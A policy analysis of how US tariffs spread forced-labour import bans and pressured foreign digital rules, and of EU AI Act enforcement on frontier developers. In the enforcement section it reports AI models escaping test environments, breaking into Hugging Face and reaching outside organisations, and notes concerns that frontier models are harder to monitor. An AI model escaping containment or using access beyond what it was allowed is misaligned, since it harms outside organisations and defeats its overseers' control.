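Before March, only the United States, Canada and Mexico had bans in force on imports made with forced labour. Canada and Mexico had committed to theirs in their trade agreement with the United States. The EU had passed a ban that applies from 14 December 2027. Several other governments had promised bans in trade agreements that they negotiated under the threat of earlier American tariffs. By July, USTR counted ten partners with such promises.

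The law firm Steptoe's survey *From Two Regimes to Many* (2026) finds at least fourteen new bans between March and the days after the tariffs began. Vietnam also announced a ban on 22 July, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026), bringing the total to at least fifteen.

| Government | Position before 12 March 2026 | Change by about the end of July 2026 | US tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Mexico | Ban in force | Canada introduced a bill to strengthen its ban | 10% |
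| EU | Ban enacted for 2027 | Published guidelines | 10%, including ordinary duty |
| Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia | Promised in trade agreements | Adopted bans | 10% |
| Ecuador, Pakistan | No ban | Adopted bans | 10% |
| Honduras, India, Sri Lanka, Trinidad and Tobago | No ban | Adopted bans before the final decision | 10%, down from a proposed 12.5% |
| Taiwan | Promised in a trade agreement | Set up a system to block goods after the tariffs began | 10%, including ordinary duty |
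| Argentina, Bangladesh, Malaysia | Promised in trade agreements | Still only promises | 10% |
| Jordan | No ban | Promised one in an agreement finalised on 21 July | 10%, down from a proposed 12.5% |
| Nicaragua, Vietnam | No ban | Adopted or announced bans | 12.5% |
| Dominican Republic, Israel | No ban | Acted within days of the tariffs | 12.5% |

Britain also pays 10%, although it has no general ban. A parliamentary committee and the country's anti-slavery commissioner have called for one.

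This is much faster than the copying of REACH or the GDPR, and the timing makes American pressure the obvious explanation for many of the new laws. But the laws have little in them so far, and Washington still lowered India's rate. India issued its ban on 13 July, ten days before the final decision. The ban lets the government prohibit goods after an inquiry but does not yet prohibit any product, according to The Wire's *Amid US Investigation, India Creates Legal Framework to Ban Forced Labour Imports* (2026). ELP's *India Introduces Enabling Framework for Forced Labour Import Restrictions* (2026) reports that India had not yet issued a procedure for those inquiries.

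The other laws differ in who has to prove what. El Salvador and Nicaragua require importers to declare that every shipment is free of forced labour. Pakistan demands evidence for goods and countries on an official list, but it has not yet listed any. In Indonesia, customs officers can stop goods only after several ministries have investigated and proved forced labour. Steptoe finds that none of the governments that adopted bans in 2026 has an enforcement record. Mexico, whose ban is three years old, has not publicised any investigation since it tightened the procedure in late 2025.

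USTR says the United States has had its own ban for nearly a century and "rigorously enforces" it. The ban dates from the early 1930s but was largely enforced only from 2016, according to Gonzalez De Aguinaga's *Forced Labour Import Bans developed and in force worldwide*. Until that year, it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. The new bans could also become effective later, particularly if Washington presses governments about specific shipments. A government that copied an AI safety law to avoid a tariff could follow India's example and give no one the means to test a model.

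Companies may change more than governments. The law firm Steptoe advises clients to build one compliance programme around the strictest American and European requirements, because it would satisfy the other national laws at little extra cost. If companies followed this advice, the result would be company spillover, but the solar industry shows that they can split their supply chains instead.

### Charging a company or a whole country

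The EU charge and the US tariffs reward compliance differently. The EU bases its charge on each plant's emissions, so a clean steelmaker pays less even if its government does nothing. It also deducts carbon costs paid abroad, euro for euro. The saving therefore grows with each improvement, however small.

The American tariff depends mainly on the exporter's country. A Norwegian exporter that has traced its whole supply chain pays the same 12.5% as one that has never checked its suppliers. Only its government can lower the rate, and a ban lowers it only to 10%, which reduces the tariff on $1 million of goods from $125,000 to $100,000. USTR has not offered a further reduction to governments that enforce their bans. Jordan received the 10% rate for a promise, while Canada received the same rate for a ban it has had since 2020, although goods that meet the rules of the North American trade agreement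 are exempt.

USTR also exempted certain products from 13 economies to encourage them to fulfil their promises or adopt and enforce bans. Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* describes these as exemptions for economies with a trade deal or arrangement with the United States. The exemptions make compliance worth more than the 2.5-point difference alone, but a government can't easily tell how much of the benefit comes from its forced-labour law and how much from the rest of its deal.

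The EU's design requires much more administration, since someone has to measure emissions at thousands of foreign plants and certify what each has paid. USTR only had to read each country's laws and judge their enforcement. It could therefore cover 60 economies in about four months, but governments could also easily satisfy its demand on paper.

### Tariffs with two purposes

A government will comply with a demand if it believes that refusing would leave it worse off. The level of the tariff therefore matters less than the difference between the tariff it would face if it refused and the one it would face if it complied. If the United States intends to charge every country at least 10%, the first ten percentage points give no government a reason to comply.

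There is strong evidence that the Trump administration intended the forced-labour tariffs to replace its earlier worldwide tariffs, which the Supreme Court struck down on 20 February 2026. The administration first replaced those with a 10% tariff that could last only 150 days without approval from Congress. Three weeks later it opened the forced-labour investigations. Lawyers at Dorsey immediately told clients, in *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming* (Townsend, Lo and colleagues, 2026), that the resulting tariffs were "intended to replace" the invalidated ones. The new tariffs began the minute the temporary one expired. For most economies with the lower rate, complying meant facing roughly the same tariff as the day before.

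Global Times' *China opposes US tariffs under 'forced labor' pretext* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, Washington promised in trade talks to keep replacement tariffs on Chinese goods at or below 20%. If so, the two governments bargained over the total tariff rate without reference to forced labour. The planned tariff-free quotas for clothing from Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia also depend on how much American material those countries import, which is not directly connected to how their workers are treated.

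Critics quoted in ABC News' *A forced-labor crackdown or an end-run around Congress?* (2026) also doubted the findings. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it laughable to suggest that countries such as Norway and Switzerland do too little about forced labour. His objection only partly addresses the issue, because a country can treat its own workers well and still import goods made by forced labour. Patrick Childress, a former US trade official, made a more damaging criticism. He saw no quick way out of the tariff, because even a country with an enforced ban on such imports would first have to satisfy Washington.

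In *From condemnation to consequences on forced labor*, Newton (2026) defends the tariffs as a shift from condemning forced labour to imposing consequences that might change behaviour. The burst of legislation partly supports her. Governments believed that a ban would earn them better treatment, and for India and Sri Lanka it did. They had much less reason to believe that enforcing the ban would earn them more. Enforcing a ban is also harder than passing one, because it means turning away goods that their own importers want and possibly offending China.

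The tariffs may also be temporary. Twenty-five American states sued to overturn them on 3 August, according to International Trade Insights' *Court of International Trade (CIT)* (2026). A group of small businesses has told the same court that USTR's report does not meet the legal requirements, as Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* reports. Even if the tariffs survive, they lapse after four years unless someone asks for an extension. If they are overturned or lapse, India would keep its power to ban imports but have less reason to use it.

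## American tariff pressure on foreign digital rules

The United States has also used access to its market to stop other governments from taxing or regulating American technology companies. This retaliation is the cost R in the model.

American officials were already using tariff pressure against foreign digital rules before Trump's second term. In January 2021 the US Trade Representative criticised digital services taxes in six countries, including Britain, India and Italy, as discriminatory. Such taxes take a few per cent of what large online companies earn from local users. The United States suspended its planned tariffs to leave time for international tax talks. Those talks had still produced no result by March 2026, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund.

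### Tariffs and deals since 2025

In February 2025, Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or rules singled out American technology companies. In April he imposed tariffs on nearly every country under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. He could change the rates within days, so he could use them to press almost any demand. He threatened the EU with a 30% tariff, and on 27 July it accepted 15% on most of its exports to the United States and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

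In a joint statement on 21 August, the US and the EU committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the statement named neither the EU's main digital competition law nor its AI Act. Four days later Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with further tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. The export restrictions would have given the US leverage through chip supply as well as through access to its market.

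The Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026 (EY, 2026), and Trump said he would raise the temporary 10% tariff that replaced them to 15% (Dorsey, 2026). In March his administration turned to Section 301. Besides the forced-labour cases, USTR opened investigations into whether 16 economies had "structural excess capacity", meaning they made more factory goods than their markets could absorb. Section 301 is slower than the emergency law because USTR has to open a case, consult the foreign government and take public comments first, so the president can't use it to answer a European fine within a week.

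The EU approved its side of the 2025 deal in June 2026. On 25 November, USTR proposed tariffs on 14 of the 16 economies, including the EU. The tariffs need a public hearing and may not take effect until January, according to *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026). *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (Nilsson, 2026) reports that the rate for the affected European industries would rise from 15% to 20%, which would conflict with the deal. Washington had also made only about three quarters of the cut it promised in its steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commission must report to the European Parliament on the deal before the end of the year, and Parliament could vote to withdraw the EU's tariff cuts.

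These changes weaken American threats over digital rules. A government that gives up a rule to secure a 15% tariff gains little if the rate rises to 20% for another reason.

### The Google fine of July 2026

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, restricts how the largest online platforms, called "gatekeepers", treat their competitors and business customers. A company usually qualifies if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of competitors or stop app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated offences, without proving that its conduct harmed competition.

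In April 2025, during the tariff conflict, the Commission imposed the first fines, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. That December USTR accused the EU of harassing American service companies and threatened to restrict European ones, naming Mistral, the French AI developer, among others. The day before, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had said that the EU was "going to protect our tech sovereignty", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

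By April 2026 the Commission was discussing the DMA with Washington "for the first time ever", according to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The talks did not stop enforcement. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) for how it ranked search results and for restricting app developers from steering customers away from its store, according to *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* (Campbell, 2026). The fine was a small fraction of the legal maximum, which was around $40 billion based on the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, of about $400 billion.

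American politicians had asked for retaliation before the fine. Two days earlier, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a letter asking for a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content. According to ITIF (2026), 25 House members backed the request. After the fine, the US trade representative said it "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal, according to *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (Euronews, 2026).

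On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices. He wrote that the penalties against American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The Commission made no immediate comment, but it has consistently denied that its rules single out American companies. It had stood firm in June after Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries with digital services taxes (China Daily, *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats*, 2026). In August, the EU again rejected American trade demands (Euronews, *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*, 2026).

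Trump's post did not open a Section 301 case, the procedure that would allow a tariff. To open one, USTR has to publish a notice and request consultations with the EU, and it appears not to have done so by late November. On 27 November an investigation of "digital discrimination" was still among those to come, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Four months after the fine, Washington had not imposed a tariff over it.

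### The tariff on Brazil

USTR sometimes carries out its threats over digital rules, as it did with Brazil. It opened a Section 301 case in July 2025, ruled against Brazil in June 2026 and announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods on 15 July. The tariff took effect on 22 July (EY, 2026). One complaint was that Brazilian courts had sent American social media companies secret orders to remove content (GHY, *USTR Finds Brazil Trade Practices Actionable Under Section 301*, 2026).

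The final decision listed digital trade and electronic payments alongside five other subjects, including ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation. Brazil therefore had no assurance that changing its digital policy alone would end the tariff. During USTR's long investigation, when a tariff was already likely, Brazilian legislators voted to speed up a bill that would regulate large digital platforms partly on the model of the DMA. American pressure did not stop them from considering European-style rules, though they may not pass the bill.

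### Whether the DMA discriminates

The fullest argument for retaliation is ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American, and American companies run nearly all the services the Commission has designated. ITIF argues that the thresholds make American companies redesign products and share data while most European competitors escape these requirements. It also objects that companies cannot defend a banned practice by showing that it benefits consumers. ITIF prefers negotiation and presents tariffs as a last resort.

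The EU answers that every company selling in Europe must obey European law, and that the thresholds depend on size, not nationality. The two gatekeepers that are not American are ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the Dutch company Booking.com. A size threshold will apply mostly to American companies as long as most of the largest platforms are American.

ITIF's argument is stronger on the DMA's design than on its application. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, Parliament's lead negotiator on the law, told the Financial Times that the EU should concentrate on the biggest platforms and not add a European gatekeeper just to please President Biden. He at least knew which companies the thresholds would catch. But ITIF's figures don't show that the Commission treats a European company more leniently than an American one of the same size, and Booking.com, like Google, has no consumer-benefit defence.

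A frontier AI rule would face the same objection. Any threshold based on computing power or capability would mostly cover American developers, along with several Chinese ones and perhaps Mistral. Neutral wording would not prevent a Section 301 case, because the statute also covers practices that USTR considers "unreasonable".

### What American pressure changed

Governments gave up several taxes and plans under American pressure, but most laws that regulate platforms survived.

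| Place | Rule or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% digital services tax | Announced its repeal in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due |
| India | 6% levy on online advertising | Abolished it from April 2025 |
| EU | Network fees, which large websites would pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic | Promised in August 2025 not to adopt them |
| Malaysia, Cambodia | Possible digital services taxes | Promised in October 2025 not to impose discriminatory ones |
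| South Korea | Platform rules and network fees | Promised in November 2025 not to discriminate against American companies, but a platform bill remained under discussion |
| Britain | 2% digital services tax and new powers over large platforms | Kept the tax in its May 2025 trade deal and used the powers on Apple and Google |
| Japan | Law on Apple's and Google's mobile platforms | Brought it fully into effect in December 2025 |
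| Brazil | Bill on large digital platforms | Legislators voted in 2026 to speed it up |
| EU | DMA | Still enforces it and fined Google in July 2026 |

Canada is Washington's clearest success. Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada gave up the tax two days later to restart them. About three quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc, so the same tariff rate threatens a much larger part of Canada's economy. India's decision to drop its digital tax is weaker evidence because, although India was negotiating with Washington at the time, it had already dropped a related 2% levy in 2024.

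The EU gave up little by promising not to adopt network fees. Telecoms companies had campaigned for them, but many member states and consumer groups opposed them, and the Commission had never proposed a law. But a later Commission cannot change its mind without breaking the deal.

American pressure has also not stopped digital taxes from spreading. In June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff if countries levied digital services taxes (CBS News, 2026). Four months later the CCIA (2026), an association of American technology companies, complained to USTR of a "proliferation" of new digital taxes. It counted 778 digital trade barriers in 76 countries and said the number was growing. The count is a poor measure of the trend, since the association added three categories that year and has an interest in a long list. Its report of new taxes seems more credible, because an industry that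 wants more American pressure has no obvious reason to invent them.

The EU itself may introduce a levy. The proposal for the next EU budget by António Costa, the president of the European Council, includes one on companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million. France supports it and Germany is open to it, but Ireland and Malta oppose it, according to Raw Story. New sources of EU revenue need unanimous approval, so a single government could block the levy for reasons unrelated to American pressure.

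American pressure seems to work best before a rule takes effect. Canada had not yet collected its tax, and Malaysia and Cambodia promised not to impose taxes they did not have. The EU, by contrast, had a law in force, officials responsible for enforcing it, and competitors of Google who wanted it enforced. Washington might therefore find it easier to discourage a country from copying a European AI law than to make the EU repeal its own. Such pressure would reduce legal copying but not company spillover, because a developer would still have to comply in Europe.

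### Digital and export-control clauses in trade agreements

The trade agreements of 2025 turned some of this pressure into written commitments. Malaysia agreed to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. It also agreed not to make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business. A regulator might break that promise by demanding access to a model's inner workings for a safety test, depending on the agreement's exceptions.

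In July 2025 Indonesia agreed, as part of a tariff deal, to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately. The United States thus used market access to obtain the equivalent of an adequacy decision without passing a general privacy law.

Other clauses spread American rules. Malaysia and Cambodia agreed to align with American export controls and to keep their companies from undermining them. In the EU's joint statement, the Commission said that it planned to adopt American security standards for technology, to keep it from reaching "destinations of concern", and that the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Washington had previously spread export controls mainly by threatening to withhold technology, but could now also offer a lower tariff. These clauses concern China's access to technology, and none requires AI developers to test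 their models for dangerous behaviour.

### The causes of the AI Omnibus

The best test of American influence on European AI law is the AI Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, three months after the joint statement, so American pressure is a plausible cause.

There is some direct evidence of American pressure on the EU's AI rules. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Shortly before the Commission published its Omnibus proposal, the Financial Times reported that EU officials had discussed adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. The proposal evidently did not satisfy the administration,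 because five days after its publication Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told European ministers that steel tariffs could fall if the EU reconsidered its digital rules.

The European campaign to loosen the rules began before Trump's re-election. In September 2024, a report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that complex digital regulation was holding back European companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. There was also a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply with them were late.

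The content of the Commission's changes is better evidence than their timing of whether American pressure shaped them. The Trump administration complained most about digital taxes, the DMA and the DSA, but the November 2025 package amended neither the DMA nor the DSA. The delay to the high-risk rules helped European manufacturers, banks and employers that use AI, as well as American suppliers. The Omnibus left in place the main duties on developers of the most capable models, most of which are American. If Washington had determined the contents, it would probably have asked for relief from those duties.

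Draghi's report fits the pattern much better. It criticised the burden of European AI and data rules but called for "strong enforcement" of the DMA, as ITIF notes with disapproval. Over the next two years, the EU loosened parts of its AI law and fined Apple, Meta and Google under the DMA. The EU would probably have postponed the high-risk AI rules without American pressure, though that pressure may have helped the delay pass by discouraging opposition.

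The effect of American pressure is harder to isolate for EU laws that make large companies check their supply chains for environmental damage and human rights abuses. In the joint statement of August 2025, the EU promised to limit these laws' effect on transatlantic trade, and it later narrowed them. But Euronews attributes the cuts to pressure from businesses, and Washington said they did not go far enough. A foreign government can get what European industry already wants without much leverage of its own.

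### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has had a law against this kind of threat since December 2023. The Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when a foreign government uses or threatens a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular decision. The EU created it after tariff threats in Trump's first term and after China blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan. The procedure has four steps:

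1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally within four months.
2. The member states decide whether it is coercion. A decision needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to persuade the foreign government to stop, through talks or mediation.
4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures against the country's goods, services, investment, intellectual property or bids for public contracts, subject to a vote by member states' representatives.

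Trump's post about the Google fine seems to fit the definition, because he threatened a tariff and said the fines would be reversed. No single government could have vetoed a response, but the EU has never used the instrument.

Its main advantage in a dispute with the United States is that it covers services. The EU sells the United States more goods than it buys, so it has fewer American goods on which to impose tariffs in return. But the United States has a surplus with the EU in digitally deliverable services, which ITIF puts at $104 billion in 2022, on exports of more than $191 billion. Restricting those exports would hurt the American companies that the tariffs are meant to protect.

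It would also hurt Europeans, who rely on American technology for roughly 90% of their cloud infrastructure, by ITIF's estimate. The EU has been reluctant to cut off data transfers to the United States for the same reason. European governments also depend on American military support and want it to continue for Ukraine. Countries that export heavily to the United States have more to lose from escalation.

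The threat to use the instrument may have had some effect. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. France called for the instrument to be used, and Trump dropped the tariff plan within days. But financial markets had also fallen, and he said he had reached the outline of an agreement with the head of NATO, so the threat was at most one of several reasons.

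In late November, the Netherlands asked the other EU member states for support against the American bill that would tighten controls on ASML's sales of chipmaking equipment to China. They backed the Dutch in principle, according to Elvis Nilsson, but when Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, wanted to discuss how the EU might respond, they said it was too early. Šefčovič said partners should agree on such measures rather than have them imposed, and proposed further talks.

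Diplomats and lawmakers told Politico that many countries were by then less afraid of a clash with the United States, after Trump's party lost the midterm elections and after years of disputes over trade and Ukraine. One EU diplomat said of the Americans, "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?"

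## The EU AI Act and the developers of frontier models

The EU postponed much of its AI Act in 2026 but kept the duties on frontier developers. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They are the best available test of whether access to the European market changes how companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handle their most capable models.

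### What the Act requires

The Act puts some duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the basic duties are to keep documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

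Stricter duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026, published by ITIF) cites an estimate that 12 developers have probably crossed the threshold, of which seven are American and only one is European.

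The developer of such a model must also:

- test it, including by trying to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce the risk that it causes large-scale harm
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

The Commission's examples of large-scale harm include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how low a risk has to be. Most of that detail is in a separate Code of Practice.

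### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show the AI Office another way that it complies with its legal duties. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

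A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating which risks it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches those limits. It then tests each new model against the limits, usually with help from outside evaluators, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the risk is too high. It normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If something goes seriously wrong, it has between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the kind of harm. Each company chooses its own risk limits, so two signatories can both follow the Code and still release models with quite different levels of risk.

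Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and criticised the rest as "overreach" (TechInformed). Meta refused to sign any of it and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path". No Chinese company was on the first list.

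The companies had reasons to sign besides agreeing with the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused to sign, which is evidence against that charge, but it still has to obey the Act and can expect more questions from the AI Office than its competitors.

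### Which duties a developer could confine to Europe

How easily a developer could comply with a duty only in Europe depends largely on whether the duty applies to the model itself or to the service through which people use it.

| Duty or measure | What it concerns | How a developer could confine it to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Model | It can't, if it offers the same model everywhere |
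| Protecting the weights from theft | Model | It would gain little, because a thief could take a copy from a less secure data centre elsewhere |
| Copyright limits on training data | Model | Train another model on different data |
| Safeguards added through training | Model | Keep two trained versions, which is cheaper if they differ only in the last stage of training |
| Filters on requests and answers | Service | Switch them on only for European users |
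| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | Service | Show the notice only in Europe |
| Documents and incident reports | Paperwork | Send them only to the AI Office |
| Withdrawal from the market | Service | Block European users, though nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model |

Testing is the hardest duty to limit to the EU, because the results apply to the same model wherever it is used. But having those results doesn't oblige the developer to act on them outside the EU. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could in principle add a filter only for European users.

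The AI Office would have good reason to reject such a filter, because someone who used the model in another country to make a pathogen or attack a computer network could still harm people in Europe. A developer that wants to show it has reduced the risk to Europeans may therefore need to reduce the risk from users elsewhere too. The same isn't true of cookie banners and chatbot notices, since a European loses nothing if a Canadian doesn't see one. So European rules on the gravest risks could have worldwide effect regardless of what it costs to keep two versions. No regulator or court appears to have tested this argument yet.

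A developer can also keep the whole model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. Meta did this with part of its Llama 4 family in 2025. Its terms barred people and companies based in the EU from directly using the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained them.

### The law after the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It resulted mostly from European industry's own campaign. It mainly gave companies with "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run hospitals, more time to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new dates.

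| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
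| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The new requirements do not apply to high-risk systems on the market before the December 2027 date unless their makers substantially change them, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems developed by the same company as their underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect companies on site or remotely and recover its costs when it establishes a breach.

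Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the Office's powers over general-purpose models escalate. The Office can demand information, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and finally require the developer to fix a problem or take the model off the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can make promises from talks with a developer legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

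The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes these powers stronger than they first appear. Officials can ask for a model's source code and weights, with as much access as the developer's employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the officials are testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings.

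Officials need staff to use these powers. The unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU added a 38-person enforcement team a few days later, according to Yam News. Pour Demain, a think tank, had recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

The limits of this leverage were already visible in the spring. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. EU officials wanted access to judge the danger to European computer systems, but as of early May, talks between Anthropic and the AI Office had not secured it. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament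 and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI used the opportunity to offer the Commission access to a cybersecurity model of its own. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the enforcement powers began in August. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told Parliament that Anthropic would then come under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU.

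Sioli's condition matters because Anthropic was not offering Mythos to the European public. Anthropic sold other models there, so it had reason to stay on good terms with the AI Office, but it lost little in Europe by holding Mythos back. A rule that depends on market access is weakest for models that a developer keeps to itself or shares with a few partners, and these may include some of the most dangerous ones.

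### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their stricter duties.

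The European Commission had planned to start enforcement gently. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice". But shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

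On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

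OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It has not found either company in breach of the Act or fined any developer under it.

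The Act may not cover the two companies' incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to such activities. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act can apply once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

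Scannell's reading fits the wording better for a model that nobody outside the company could yet use. The official's argument rests mainly on where the damage occurred, but the exemption depends on what the developer was doing. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that one of the models was already on sale in Europe, or that the tests revealed weak security around models that were. Signatories to the Code are also expected to assess risks throughout a model's development, but a voluntary code can't widen the law. If the exemption applies, a developer could cause serious harm in Europe through a test and face no penalty under the Act.

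Campaigners and researchers have raised another weakness in an open letter to EU leaders. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office now has the legal power to make many of these checks, and the first evaluation it orders will show more about its capacity to do so than written questions can.

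### The forecast of 2022

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed early forecast of the Act's influence abroad, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost two years before the EU adopted the law. They expected companies to follow parts of the Act outside the EU and other governments to copy parts of it into their own laws.

They based the half of the forecast about companies on Bradford's conditions and thought the EU would meet most of them. They expected customers to keep buying compliant products even if the rules made them somewhat more expensive or less capable. They also expected separate versions of some products to be expensive, because developers would have to split the versions early in development.

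Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect in high-risk AI, which they estimated at 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. Their best candidates included medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software. They expected less from credit scoring and many government uses, where suppliers mostly serve one region. They doubted the United States would have comparable influence, because they thought it unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU.

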